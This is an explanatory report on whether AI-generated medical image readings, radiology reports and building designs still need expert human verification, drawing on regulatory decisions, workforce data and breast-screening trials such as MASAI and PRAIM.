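# Whether AI-generated designs and medical images still need expert human verification

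## What AI produces in imaging and building design, and who has checked it

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, mammograms, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Architects and engineers design buildings, and a local building department checks their drawings against the building code before construction starts. Artificial intelligence now does some of this work, including interpreting scans, writing up the findings, producing some of the images, and generating building layouts and calculations. Hospitals, professional bodies and regulators disagree about how much of this output an expert must still check.

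### Four kinds of output

An AI reading is software's interpretation of a recorded scan. For instance, a program may outline a small nodule on a chest CT. The reading doesn't change the scan, so a radiologist who doubts it can check the original image.

A draft report is text that AI writes for a radiologist to correct and sign, such as a few sentences on the lungs, heart and ribs in a chest X-ray. The wording can also introduce errors, such as placing a real nodule in the wrong lung.

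An AI-made image is a medical image whose pixels come partly or wholly from a learned model. An MRI scanner can shorten the examination by collecting a fraction of the usual measurements, and a model trained on earlier scans then reconstructs the full image. Other models synthesise an image that no scanner recorded, such as a CT-like image computed from an MRI scan. A radiologist may be unable to tell which details came from the patient and which from the model.

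AI-generated building design includes several kinds of output, and mistakes in some are much more serious than in others. For a four-storey block of flats, a concept picture shows how the street front might look, and a floor plan arranges the rooms, stairs and corridors. Permit drawings add the dimensions, materials and escape routes that a building department needs to see. Structural sizing sets the depth of the beams and the thickness of the columns. An undersized beam can make a floor collapse, while a mistake in the concept picture only means redrawing it.

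The growth of AI imaging software is publicly recorded because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise AI medical devices before companies sell them. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 1,430 authorised devices between 1995 and the end of 2025, including 1,094 in radiology. The FDA authorised 331 devices in 2025 alone. Of the 1,430 devices, 1,376 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. By September 2026, the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries across all specialties, according to the vendor site IntuitionLabs, which also repeats the FDA's warning that the list is not comprehensive. The FDA (2026) was still asking manufacturers and clinicians that autumn how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind most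 draft reports. Design software needs no comparable authorisation in the United States, so nobody has an equivalent count for buildings.

Hospitals may not use an authorised device, or may find that it saves them no work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department replied, found AI in 75% of departments. More than half used it to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those reported no effect on their workload. Using AI to draft reports, which the College considers more promising, remained uncommon.

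### The checks that existed before AI

In ordinary hospital work, one radiologist reads a scan and signs a report, and in most cases no one else checks it. Errors come out later, if a biopsy contradicts the report or the patient returns with worse symptoms. The Colombian newspaper El Espectador cites estimates that human readers err in 3% to 5% of imaging diagnoses, or about 40 million times a year worldwide. Any comparison with AI has to use that error rate as the baseline, rather than zero.

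Breast screening programmes in much of Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles their disagreements. Programmes in the United States generally rely on one radiologist.

Building design separates the designer from the checker more firmly. In the United States, a licensed architect or engineer seals the drawings and thereby takes legal responsibility for them. An official of the building authority then checks the drawings against the code, a step called plan review. Inspectors later visit the site, which gives the authority another chance to find faults before people move in. According to Pro Builder, a code official may work as a manager, a plan reviewer or an inspector, or combine two or three of those jobs.

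### Verification and the measures of accuracy

Verification means finding out whether a particular output is correct. Testing a system on thousands of past cases shows only how often it is correct. A hospital may know that its software finds 95% of lung nodules and still not know whether the software missed one in the current patient.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader, whether human or software, flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of people in the group who have the disease. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 scans from a group with 1% prevalence.

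| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Predictive values measure how often the program's answers are correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that show disease, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flagged scans are therefore false alarms, even though the program is right about nine in ten of the sick and nine in ten of the healthy. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are healthy, here 891 out of 892, or 99.9%.

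Most of this follows from prevalence. If 20% of the patients were ill, the same program would flag 180 of the 200 sick people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value would rise to 69% and its negative predictive value would fall to 97%. A predictive value measured in a specialist clinic therefore does not apply to screening, where nearly everyone is well. A high negative predictive value can also mean very little in screening, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 990 of the 1,000 people in the table and still find no disease.

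Averages also don't show which cases each reader gets wrong. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave El Espectador a hypothetical example in which AI detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%. He argued that a hospital would be wrong to conclude it can do without the radiologists, because they will catch some of the 5% that the software missed. The share they catch depends on whether people and software tend to miss the same nodules, which can't be determined from the two percentages.

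The same measures apply to plan review, with a code violation in place of the disease.

### Whether there are fewer experts

Many proposals to let AI work unchecked start from the premise that experts are becoming scarce. This can mean that the number of experts is falling or that it is growing more slowly than the work. Radiology is mostly in the second situation.

The number of consultant radiologists, the senior grade, rose by 4.3% in the UK between 2024 and 2025. Complex imaging, mainly CT and MRI, rose by 9% in England in the latest financial year on record. Over five years, consultant numbers grew by an average of 3.9% a year and complex scans by 5.9%, so there are now about a tenth more complex scans per consultant. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030. That figure depends on the College's own estimate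 of how many radiologists safe care requires, and the College represents radiologists. Its counts of doctors and scans are more reliable. The College also concedes that some demand is unnecessary, because doctors order scans where an examination or a senior colleague's opinion would do.

Lack of money is a large part of the reason the UK is short of radiologists. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share of the year before. There is no lack of applicants, since eleven doctors compete for each training place. Meanwhile, hospitals send scans to outside companies for reporting, and 90% of radiology leaders worry that their own staff need to double-check those reports, according to the Royal College of Radiologists.

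The number of US radiologists is also rising. It grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, according to the Neiman Institute, a research body of the American College of Radiology, but imaging volumes grew faster. Christensen, Parikh and colleagues modelled the future workforce in *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, using Medicare's files on practising doctors, the number of new trainees and the rate at which radiologists leave. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports their projection that the number of radiologists will rise from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055 if training posts stay fixed, or to 52,591 if they grow. The share of radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. If it stays at its post-pandemic level, the Institute expects 20.9% more radiologists by 2055, compared with 17% more MRI scans and 25% more CT scans,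 which implies that the shortage will neither close nor get much worse.

Some groups within these totals have shrunk. The number of US radiologists who work mainly with children fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023. In small and medium-sized UK hospitals, the number of consultants fell by an average of 1.4% a year over five years, while large hospitals gained staff. National figures can therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular hospital has anyone to check a child's scan.

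The evidence on architecture is less consistent. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which brings together the US licensing boards, counted 123,398 architects in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to Architect Magazine's *Only 3 Percent of Architects Are Under 30*. In a passage reproduced in ArchCareersGuide's *NCARB BY THE NUMBERS 2026* (2026), NCARB suggests that some boards may have changed how they report licences and that some architects may have renewed late. It still expects the number to fall as older architects retire, since 14% are over 65. Only 3% are under 30, but few people could be licensed by that age, since new architects took an average of 12.3 years to earn a licence. There is also not more work than architects can handle at present, as Architect Magazine describes a prolonged slowdown in design activity, with layoffs in some markets.

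The UK register of architects shrank from 42,170 names in January 2022 (Architects Registration Board, *Register of Architects*, 2022) to 38,981 in 2024 (Architects Registration Board, *2025 year in review*). The Board's fee guidance, *Annual Retention Fee* (2025), attributes the decline largely to people who no longer work as architects. *Performance Monitoring Update* (Simpson, 2026), a paper by the Board's chief executive, supports this, reporting that the share of registrants over retirement age fell from 11% in 2024 to 5.6% in January 2026. On a register of about 39,000, that is about 2,000 people, many of whom had probably already stopped checking drawings. The register is also a poor count of who designs buildings, because UK law protects only the title "architect" and anyone may do the work under another name (Specification Online, *RIBA President will not renew ARB registration*,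 2025). The president of the Royal Institute of British Architects gave up his registration in protest at this.

The evidence is weakest for plan reviewers, because the available figures describe the ages of people who answered surveys. The International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, received more than 4,800 responses to its 2025 survey, according to *State of the Building Safety Industry Report Provides a Glimpse* (Bedigian, 2025). Only about two-fifths of the respondents specialised in building safety, and a quarter worked in architecture, engineering or construction. The Council says that 56% plan to retire within ten years. *The Code Department Squeeze* (Carr and McOsker, 2026) compares this survey with one from 2014, in which 85% of respondents were over 45. In the 2025 survey, 78.8% were Baby Boomers or members of Generation X, and nearly all of that group would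 have been about 45 or older. If the two samples are comparable at all, the workforce has not aged in a decade, and younger people have replaced at least some of those who left. Neither survey shows that the number of reviewers has fallen. Carr and McOsker make a stronger case about time pressure, because several states have passed "shot clocks", laws that set deadlines for permit decisions, and each retirement most affects departments with one or two staff.

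### Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the US grew during those years and afterward. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the growth to AI making radiologists more effective, which raised demand for them. The UK census offers little support for that explanation, since most departments that use AI to interpret images have noticed no change in their workload.

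On March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, raised a narrower version of the idea. He told a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," but said the state would first have to change its rules. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* describes his proposal for breast screening, in which AI would read every mammogram first and radiologists would check those it called abnormal. Applied to the table above, radiologists would read 108 scans instead of 1,000 and could dismiss the 99 false alarms. They would not catch the one missed case, because it would be among the 892 scans they never opened.

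Radiologists objected at once. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause patient harm and death. Quee (2026), president of the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, took a milder position in *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*, welcoming technology that strengthens physicians' judgment but opposing its use to replace them. Neither Suhail nor Quee gave figures on how many cancers would go undetected.

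Another panellist, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, did give a figure. He called his network's software "actually better than human beings", though Semafor attributes that remark to Katz. Lubarsky said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That is a negative predictive value of 99.97%, which is high mostly because few of these women have cancer. If 50 in every 10,000 had it, a program that called every mammogram normal would reach 99.5%. On the same assumption, Lubarsky's figure implies that the software finds roughly 94% of cancers, which would be a good result. To show that the software beats radiologists, Westchester would also need to know how many cancers its radiologists miss among the same women, and how many healthy women each method calls back.

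## Establishing what a correct output would be

Checking an AI output requires knowing what a correct one would be. Researchers score outputs against a reference standard, which is whatever they take as the truth. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* uses this term rather than "ground truth" because the experts who label medical images are influenced by their own habits and training.

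How to establish the correct output depends on what the software is asked to identify. A radiologist can check for hazy patches on a chest CT by looking at the scan, but the scan alone can't confirm COVID-19, because other diseases cause the same patches. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* uses this example to warn that a model may learn to diagnose COVID-19 whenever it detects haze, if that was the usual diagnosis when its developers collected the training scans.

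### Rules and calculations

For some outputs, any trained person can work out the correct answer. Suppose a building code requires 5 mm of exit width per occupant, and a floor plan shows a hall for 300 people. The exits must total at least 1,500 mm in width, so a plan with a single 1,200 mm door is wrong. A plan reviewer can find this error in minutes, before construction starts, and a second reviewer would get the same answer.

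The strength a beam needs can be calculated in a similar way. For an evenly loaded beam resting on a support at each end, the largest bending moment (the turning effect it must resist) is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. A load of 10 kN per metre gives 45 kN·m over 6 metres and 80 kN·m over 8 metres, so a beam that AI copied from the shorter span might be far too weak for the longer one. An engineer can check one beam in minutes, though a whole frame takes longer.

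Both answers depend on correct inputs. If the hall will really hold 500 people, or the floor will carry library shelves instead of desks, the arithmetic can be right and the building still unsafe. If nobody does the calculation, a design mistake may go unnoticed until there is a fire or the floor carries its full load.

### Later outcomes

For many imaging results, the correct answer can't be calculated and has to come from later evidence. *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* lists surgery, pathology and clinical follow-up among the possible sources. In a biopsy, a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it, usually within days or weeks. Because the patient has to undergo a procedure, doctors mostly reserve biopsies for people whose scans look suspicious. False alarms therefore come to light sooner than cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

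Researchers fill this gap by following patients over time. They might count a mammogram as truly normal if the woman has no cancer diagnosis in the next two years. This is useful for testing software, but it comes too late for a woman whose cancer has been growing during that time. It can also mislabel scans, since a cancer that appears after 18 months may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

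A leak can be evidence that a building's design was faulty. An experienced architect may notice on the drawings that a waterproof layer stops short of a window sill. If no one notices, the occupants find out when a damp patch appears, perhaps several winters later, and a surveyor may have to open the wall to find the source. Even then, the leak doesn't prove the design was faulty, because the builder may not have followed it.

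### Expert consensus

When the outcome would take too long to learn or would never be known, researchers ask several experts and take the majority view, or have them discuss the case until they agree. Both methods take up experts' time, and neither can reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes the problem in bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that at least 10% of the marrow cells be abnormal plasma cells, and specialists disagree about which cells qualify. If one specialist counts 48 in a sample of 500 and another counts 52, their counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A majority vote gives each borderline cell a definite label and discards the disagreement. A program that scores 94% against such labels agrees with the panel 94% of the time, but it may be right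 about the patients more or less often.

*Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?* (2020) compared two sets of labels for dividing cells in the same tumour images. The differences affected both the models trained on the labels and the scores those models received. As one remedy, it discusses staining the tissue with antibodies that mark dividing cells, which replaces part of the experts' judgement with a physical measurement.

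A consensus is an even weaker standard when it includes the AI's own answer. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study by Ndiaye and colleagues that compared commercial software with radiologists on 50 cat and dog X-ray cases. The study treated the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software together as the correct answer. On average, fewer than six radiologists read each case, so the software's vote could decide a close call in its own favour. Also, 84% of the findings were normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have scored 84%.

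### Questions on which competent experts differ

Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because the profession has never fully written down its standard. That is true of some disagreements, but others have a correct answer. An ambiguous shadow on a lung scan either is a tumour or isn't, and a biopsy or a later scan may show which. Until then, an accurate report has to express uncertainty, for example by saying "probably normal", and software that can only answer yes or no can't do that.

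The question of whether a floor plan is good has no single correct answer to discover. One architect may prefer an open kitchen because it brings in light, and another a closed one because it keeps out noise. The client can turn some preferences into requirements, such as a window in every bathroom, which anyone can then check. People who live in the flat may find after a year that the layout annoys them, but other occupants could reasonably disagree. An expert can judge the layout, but a second expert's disagreement doesn't show that the first was wrong.

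### Whether checking is easier than producing

The case for having experts check AI-generated work, rather than produce it themselves, assumes that checking takes less effort. This is clearly true for a stair dimension such as width, because the designer has to fit the staircase around the rooms, structure and escape routes, while the checker takes one measurement.

It is much less true of a normal scan. A radiologist can confirm a nodule that software has marked by looking at one spot, but confirming that there is no nodule means searching the whole image, which is the same work as reading it without the software. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, finding the one missed case would mean searching all 892 unflagged scans, and the radiologist could still overlook it. Building design has the same difficulty, since checking one stair is quick but confirming that a set of drawings contains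 no violations is not.

In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) compared labelling from scratch with correcting existing labels in three animal pathology tasks. Ten experts first labelled cells on microscope images themselves. At least two weeks later, they corrected labels that they believed were computer-generated. The researchers had planted errors in these labels.

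The time saved depended on the task. In samples from horses with asthma, where the cell types look clearly different, correcting labels took an average of 15 seconds per image, compared with 106 seconds when starting from scratch, and the experts fixed 78% of the cells with a wrong type. When they graded cells after bleeding in the lung, which means placing each cell on a continuous scale, correcting took 45 seconds and starting from scratch took 51, not a statistically significant difference. They restored only 10% of the cells whose labels the researchers had deleted, although they had found 28% of the same cells when working alone.

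The third task was to find dividing cells, which are rare and hard to recognise, in dog tumours. Correcting existing labels took a third as long as starting from scratch, but the experts left 71% to 84% of the false labels in place, depending on how convincing the labels were. They restored 18% to 41% of the deleted labels, compared with the 26% to 66% they had found unaided. Some of the time saved therefore came from checking less thoroughly.

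The experts' overall agreement with the reference labels nevertheless rose from 0.43 to 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of that gain came from the experiment's design, because Marzahl and colleagues had made the supplied labels by deleting a fifth of the reference labels and adding an equal number of false ones. An expert who accepted every supplied label would therefore have agreed with most of the reference.

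### The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology software

The same question came up in a regulatory dispute over whether radiologists would notice if their software became unreliable. In October 2025, the imaging software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from premarket review. The FDA (2025) asked for public comments on four types of device, including software that detects or helps diagnose disease and software that alerts doctors to urgent scans. According to Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, manufacturers that already had a clearance could have expanded what their software does without a new application if they trained users and monitored performance after sale.

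The FDA denied the petition to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) requirements in a letter dated April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition had claimed radiologists would readily detect harmful changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that nobody may know a patient's true condition until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis. It noted that in breast screening, a doctor can't definitively tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The argument is even stronger for a cancer that the software fails to flag, because a clear result doesn't normally lead to a biopsy. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* that the agency also cited the limits of monitoring devices after sale.

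Harrison.ai still maintains that clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations, and it wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of expensive studies with many readers. Radiologists can dismiss a mark on an obviously harmless structure, but the FDA argues that they often can't do more than that when they read the image, so their agreement with the software is weak evidence that it works.

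Over several years, the FDA put every application in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. The FDA concludes that experience with one device doesn't guarantee adequate testing of the next, while Harrison.ai thinks the holds suggest that the agency asks for too much. The holds alone can't show who is right, and Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in the answer. As an alternative, the FDA pointed to plans in which a manufacturer specifies future updates in advance, so that it needn't apply again for each one.

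### When AI helps to create the reference standard

Labelling images is slow, so developers increasingly let AI suggest labels for people to correct. If they then use those labels to test AI, the result depends on how independent the labels are.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. In its crossover study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, both with and without AI assistance, in two sessions 28 days apart. The AI was deliberately imperfect and agreed with the public labels on 35 of the 50 images. Its developers had trained it on other images from the same public collection.

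The students' accuracy, scored against the public labels, rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. They judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. This gain was not statistically significant in the main test, although two secondary tests showed a small benefit. Most of the original gain came from the 23 uncertain images, where the AI had moved students towards the public label.

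The panel's grades were not clearly better than the public ones. Before discussion, the three readers' agreement on the full grading scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The study shows that AI's measured benefit depends on the reference standard, but it doesn't show that the standard drifts towards the AI, because the students' answers never became a reference standard.

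Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured that drift directly, in text. They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The researchers then scored labels from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or omits right ones.

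GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the score rose only because people adopted them. Some suggestions may have been better than what people chose unaided, but the higher score can't show that. The suggestions didn't save time, though the assisted workers also had to answer an extra question about each excerpt.

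These workers were not experts, and the themes were open to interpretation. Other studies found less of a problem. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) compared annotators who saw suggestions with annotators who didn't, and judged the bias negligible. In *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist outlined internal bleeding on 57 CT scans. Correcting an AI outline took a median of 69 seconds, compared with 602 seconds for drawing one from scratch. A second radiologist, who didn't know the source of each outline, gave the corrected ones an average of 8.4 out of 9 and the hand-drawn ones 7.8. Only one radiologist made the outlines and only one graded them, but the study suggests that AI help is safer when the reviewer can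 see the whole answer laid over the image.

The risk is greatest where people are unsure, because they have little reason to reject a plausible suggestion. Developers can reduce it by having experts label the test cases before seeing any AI output, or by using biopsy or follow-up results where these exist. Developers of software that checks drawings would need the same precaution if they tested it against decisions that plan reviewers had made with AI help.

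### How eight outputs can be checked

The table runs roughly from the outputs that are easiest to check to those with no agreed answer.

| Output | Reference standard | When an error can come to light | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair or exit width | Building code and number of occupants | Within minutes | Plan reviewer |
| Beam size | Calculation from the span and loads | Minutes to hours | Structural engineer |
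| Outline of bleeding on a CT scan | The scan itself, as an expert sees it | About a minute | Radiologist |
| Suspicious area on a mammogram | Biopsy | Days or weeks | Pathologist |
| Mammogram reported as normal | Follow-up | Often months or years | Radiologist who searches the whole image again, or doctors who later diagnose a cancer |
| Waterproofing detail | Building stays dry | On the drawing if an expert notices, otherwise after rain, perhaps years later | Architect beforehand, occupants and surveyor afterwards |
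| Early arthritis on a knee X-ray | Expert consensus | When experts compare grades, though they may not agree | Panel of radiologists |
| Quality of a flat's layout | The client's requirements, then opinion | At once for a stated requirement, possibly never for the rest | Client, architect and occupants |

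## Deciding which screening mammograms a radiologist still reads

Missed cancers are discovered so late that a screening programme can't tell from daily experience whether leaving some mammograms unread is safe. It needs studies of large groups of women. Evidence of this kind is better for breast screening than for any other use of AI in imaging, and it comes mostly from European programmes that use double reading.

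Those programmes can fit AI into the work in four ways, listed here from the most human reading to the least.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Radiologists per mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Third reader | Flags mammograms for extra discussion | Two |
| Second reader | Replaces one radiologist's opinion | One, with arbitration of disagreements |
| Triage | Sorts mammograms by risk | One for low risk, two for high risk |
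| Autonomous clearance | Reports low-risk mammograms as normal | None for the cleared group, one or two for the rest |

Each arrangement affects recalls as well as missed cancers. A programme recalls a woman when it invites her back for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy.

### AI as a third reader

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added AI to the usual double reading of mammograms from 15,356 women in a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Every mammogram that scored 10 or that either radiologist found suspicious then went to a consensus meeting.

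Double reading found 105 cancers, and the software's flags led to 10 more, an increase of 9.5%. The flags also raised the number of mammograms discussed at the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of women recalled from 689 to 838, which is about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. But all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, so finding them early may have helped the women less than the 9.5% increase implies.

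The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. This supports Langlotz's argument that radiologists will catch some of what software misses. The study can't show how many cancers both missed, because it counted only cancers found at screening, not those that appeared later.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Aberdeen, Scotland, with a different product. The software flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom double reading had not recalled. Human readers looked at these mammograms again, spending 30 seconds or less on most of them. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. Readers had already discussed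 four of the 11 at arbitration and decided against a recall.

Using AI as a third reader doesn't help a programme short of radiologists, because two people still read every mammogram and then have to consider the AI's flags as well.

### AI as the second reader

If AI replaces one of the two readers, the number of human readings falls by about half. The software's results will differ from the remaining reader's more often than a colleague's would, so the outcome depends heavily on arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement with old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres of the National Health Service (NHS). They kept the first reader's original opinion and replaced the second reader's with the output of Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then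 settled the cases that needed arbitration. Google employees co-wrote the study.

Because the women's records covered the 39 months after screening, Warren and colleagues could count interval cancers as well as cancers found at the next screening round three years later. Measured against all of these, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures are low because readers had not detected many of the later cancers at the original screening. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without it. Screen readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading, so the saving in time was smaller than 46%.

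Before arbitration, AI or the first reader flagged 32.4% of the women who later had interval cancers, compared with 15.4% flagged by two human readers. After arbitration, those figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Arbitrators overruled correct AI recommendations to recall 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Human review therefore removed most of the early detection that AI might have provided.

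The arbitrators had good reason not to accept the AI's advice automatically. Experts knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the software had marked the wrong place. In those cases, an arbitrator who saw nothing wrong at the marked spot was right about that spot. Arbitration also removed many false alarms. Without it, specificity in the AI arm would have been 88.2%, and about 3,900 more healthy women would have been recalled. Earlier mammograms often influence these decisions. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing an AI flag was that the area had not changed since the woman's last screening.

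The London study used past cases, so its readers knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of current practice, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women, according to de Vries and colleagues.

### MASAI and triage to one or two radiologists

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Because assignment was random, the screening method is the most likely cause of any large difference between the groups.

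In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to ScienceBlog. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers then followed both groups for two years so they could count interval cancers.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
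| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a result worse than a preset limit, in this case an interval cancer rate 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore met its aim, but it can't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could explain the difference. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive only.

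The gain in sensitivity was larger than chance would easily explain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening round, so AI found them sooner. Others might never have harmed the women, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis). Two years of follow-up can't show how many cancers were of each kind.

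AI reduced the screen-reading workload by 44%, a figure De Vries and colleagues trace to an earlier analysis of 80,033 of the women. If one radiologist still reads every mammogram, the saving can't be much larger, because removing the second reading of every mammogram would save only 50%.

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial did not test whether AI could clear mammograms alone. It shows that a low-risk mammogram doesn't need a second radiologist if the first has AI's help. It can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the AI's marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

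Two randomised trials in Norway may help separate them. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, the first needs about 140,000 women, and its radiologists don't see the AI's results until the consensus meeting. In the second, planned for about 40,000 women, radiologists will see the results from the start. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram in both trials.

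Some health services are acting before those results are available. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. In Italy, a new recommendation suggests that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists to read it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*.

### PRAIM and the mammograms tagged as normal

To judge whether a mammogram could go unread by any radiologist, a screening programme needs to know how many cancers are among those AI labels normal. The largest source of such data is PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 461,818 women who attended between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the authors worked for Vara, the Berlin company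 that makes the software.

The software scored each mammogram for suspicion and tagged those with very low scores as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged a mammogram with a very high score to be normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

PRAIM ran inside the ordinary screening programme and let radiologists decide, for each mammogram, whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to groups at random. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer. Unexpectedly, some radiologists used it for mammograms tagged as normal and then went back to their usual viewer for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer initially couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. As a result, the comparison group had more than its share of likely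 cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group. After the correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a rise of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction. Several alternative calculations gave similar results, but MASAI is better evidence that AI improves detection because it randomised its participants and didn't need this correction.

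In PRAIM, the software tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal, or 56.7% of the total. Two radiologists still read each one, and 45 cancers were found in this group, 1.6% of the 2,881 in the study. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women from the group, and one in 68 of them was diagnosed with cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in the study.

Radiologists read every mammogram in the study, but Eisemann and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged ones. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower.

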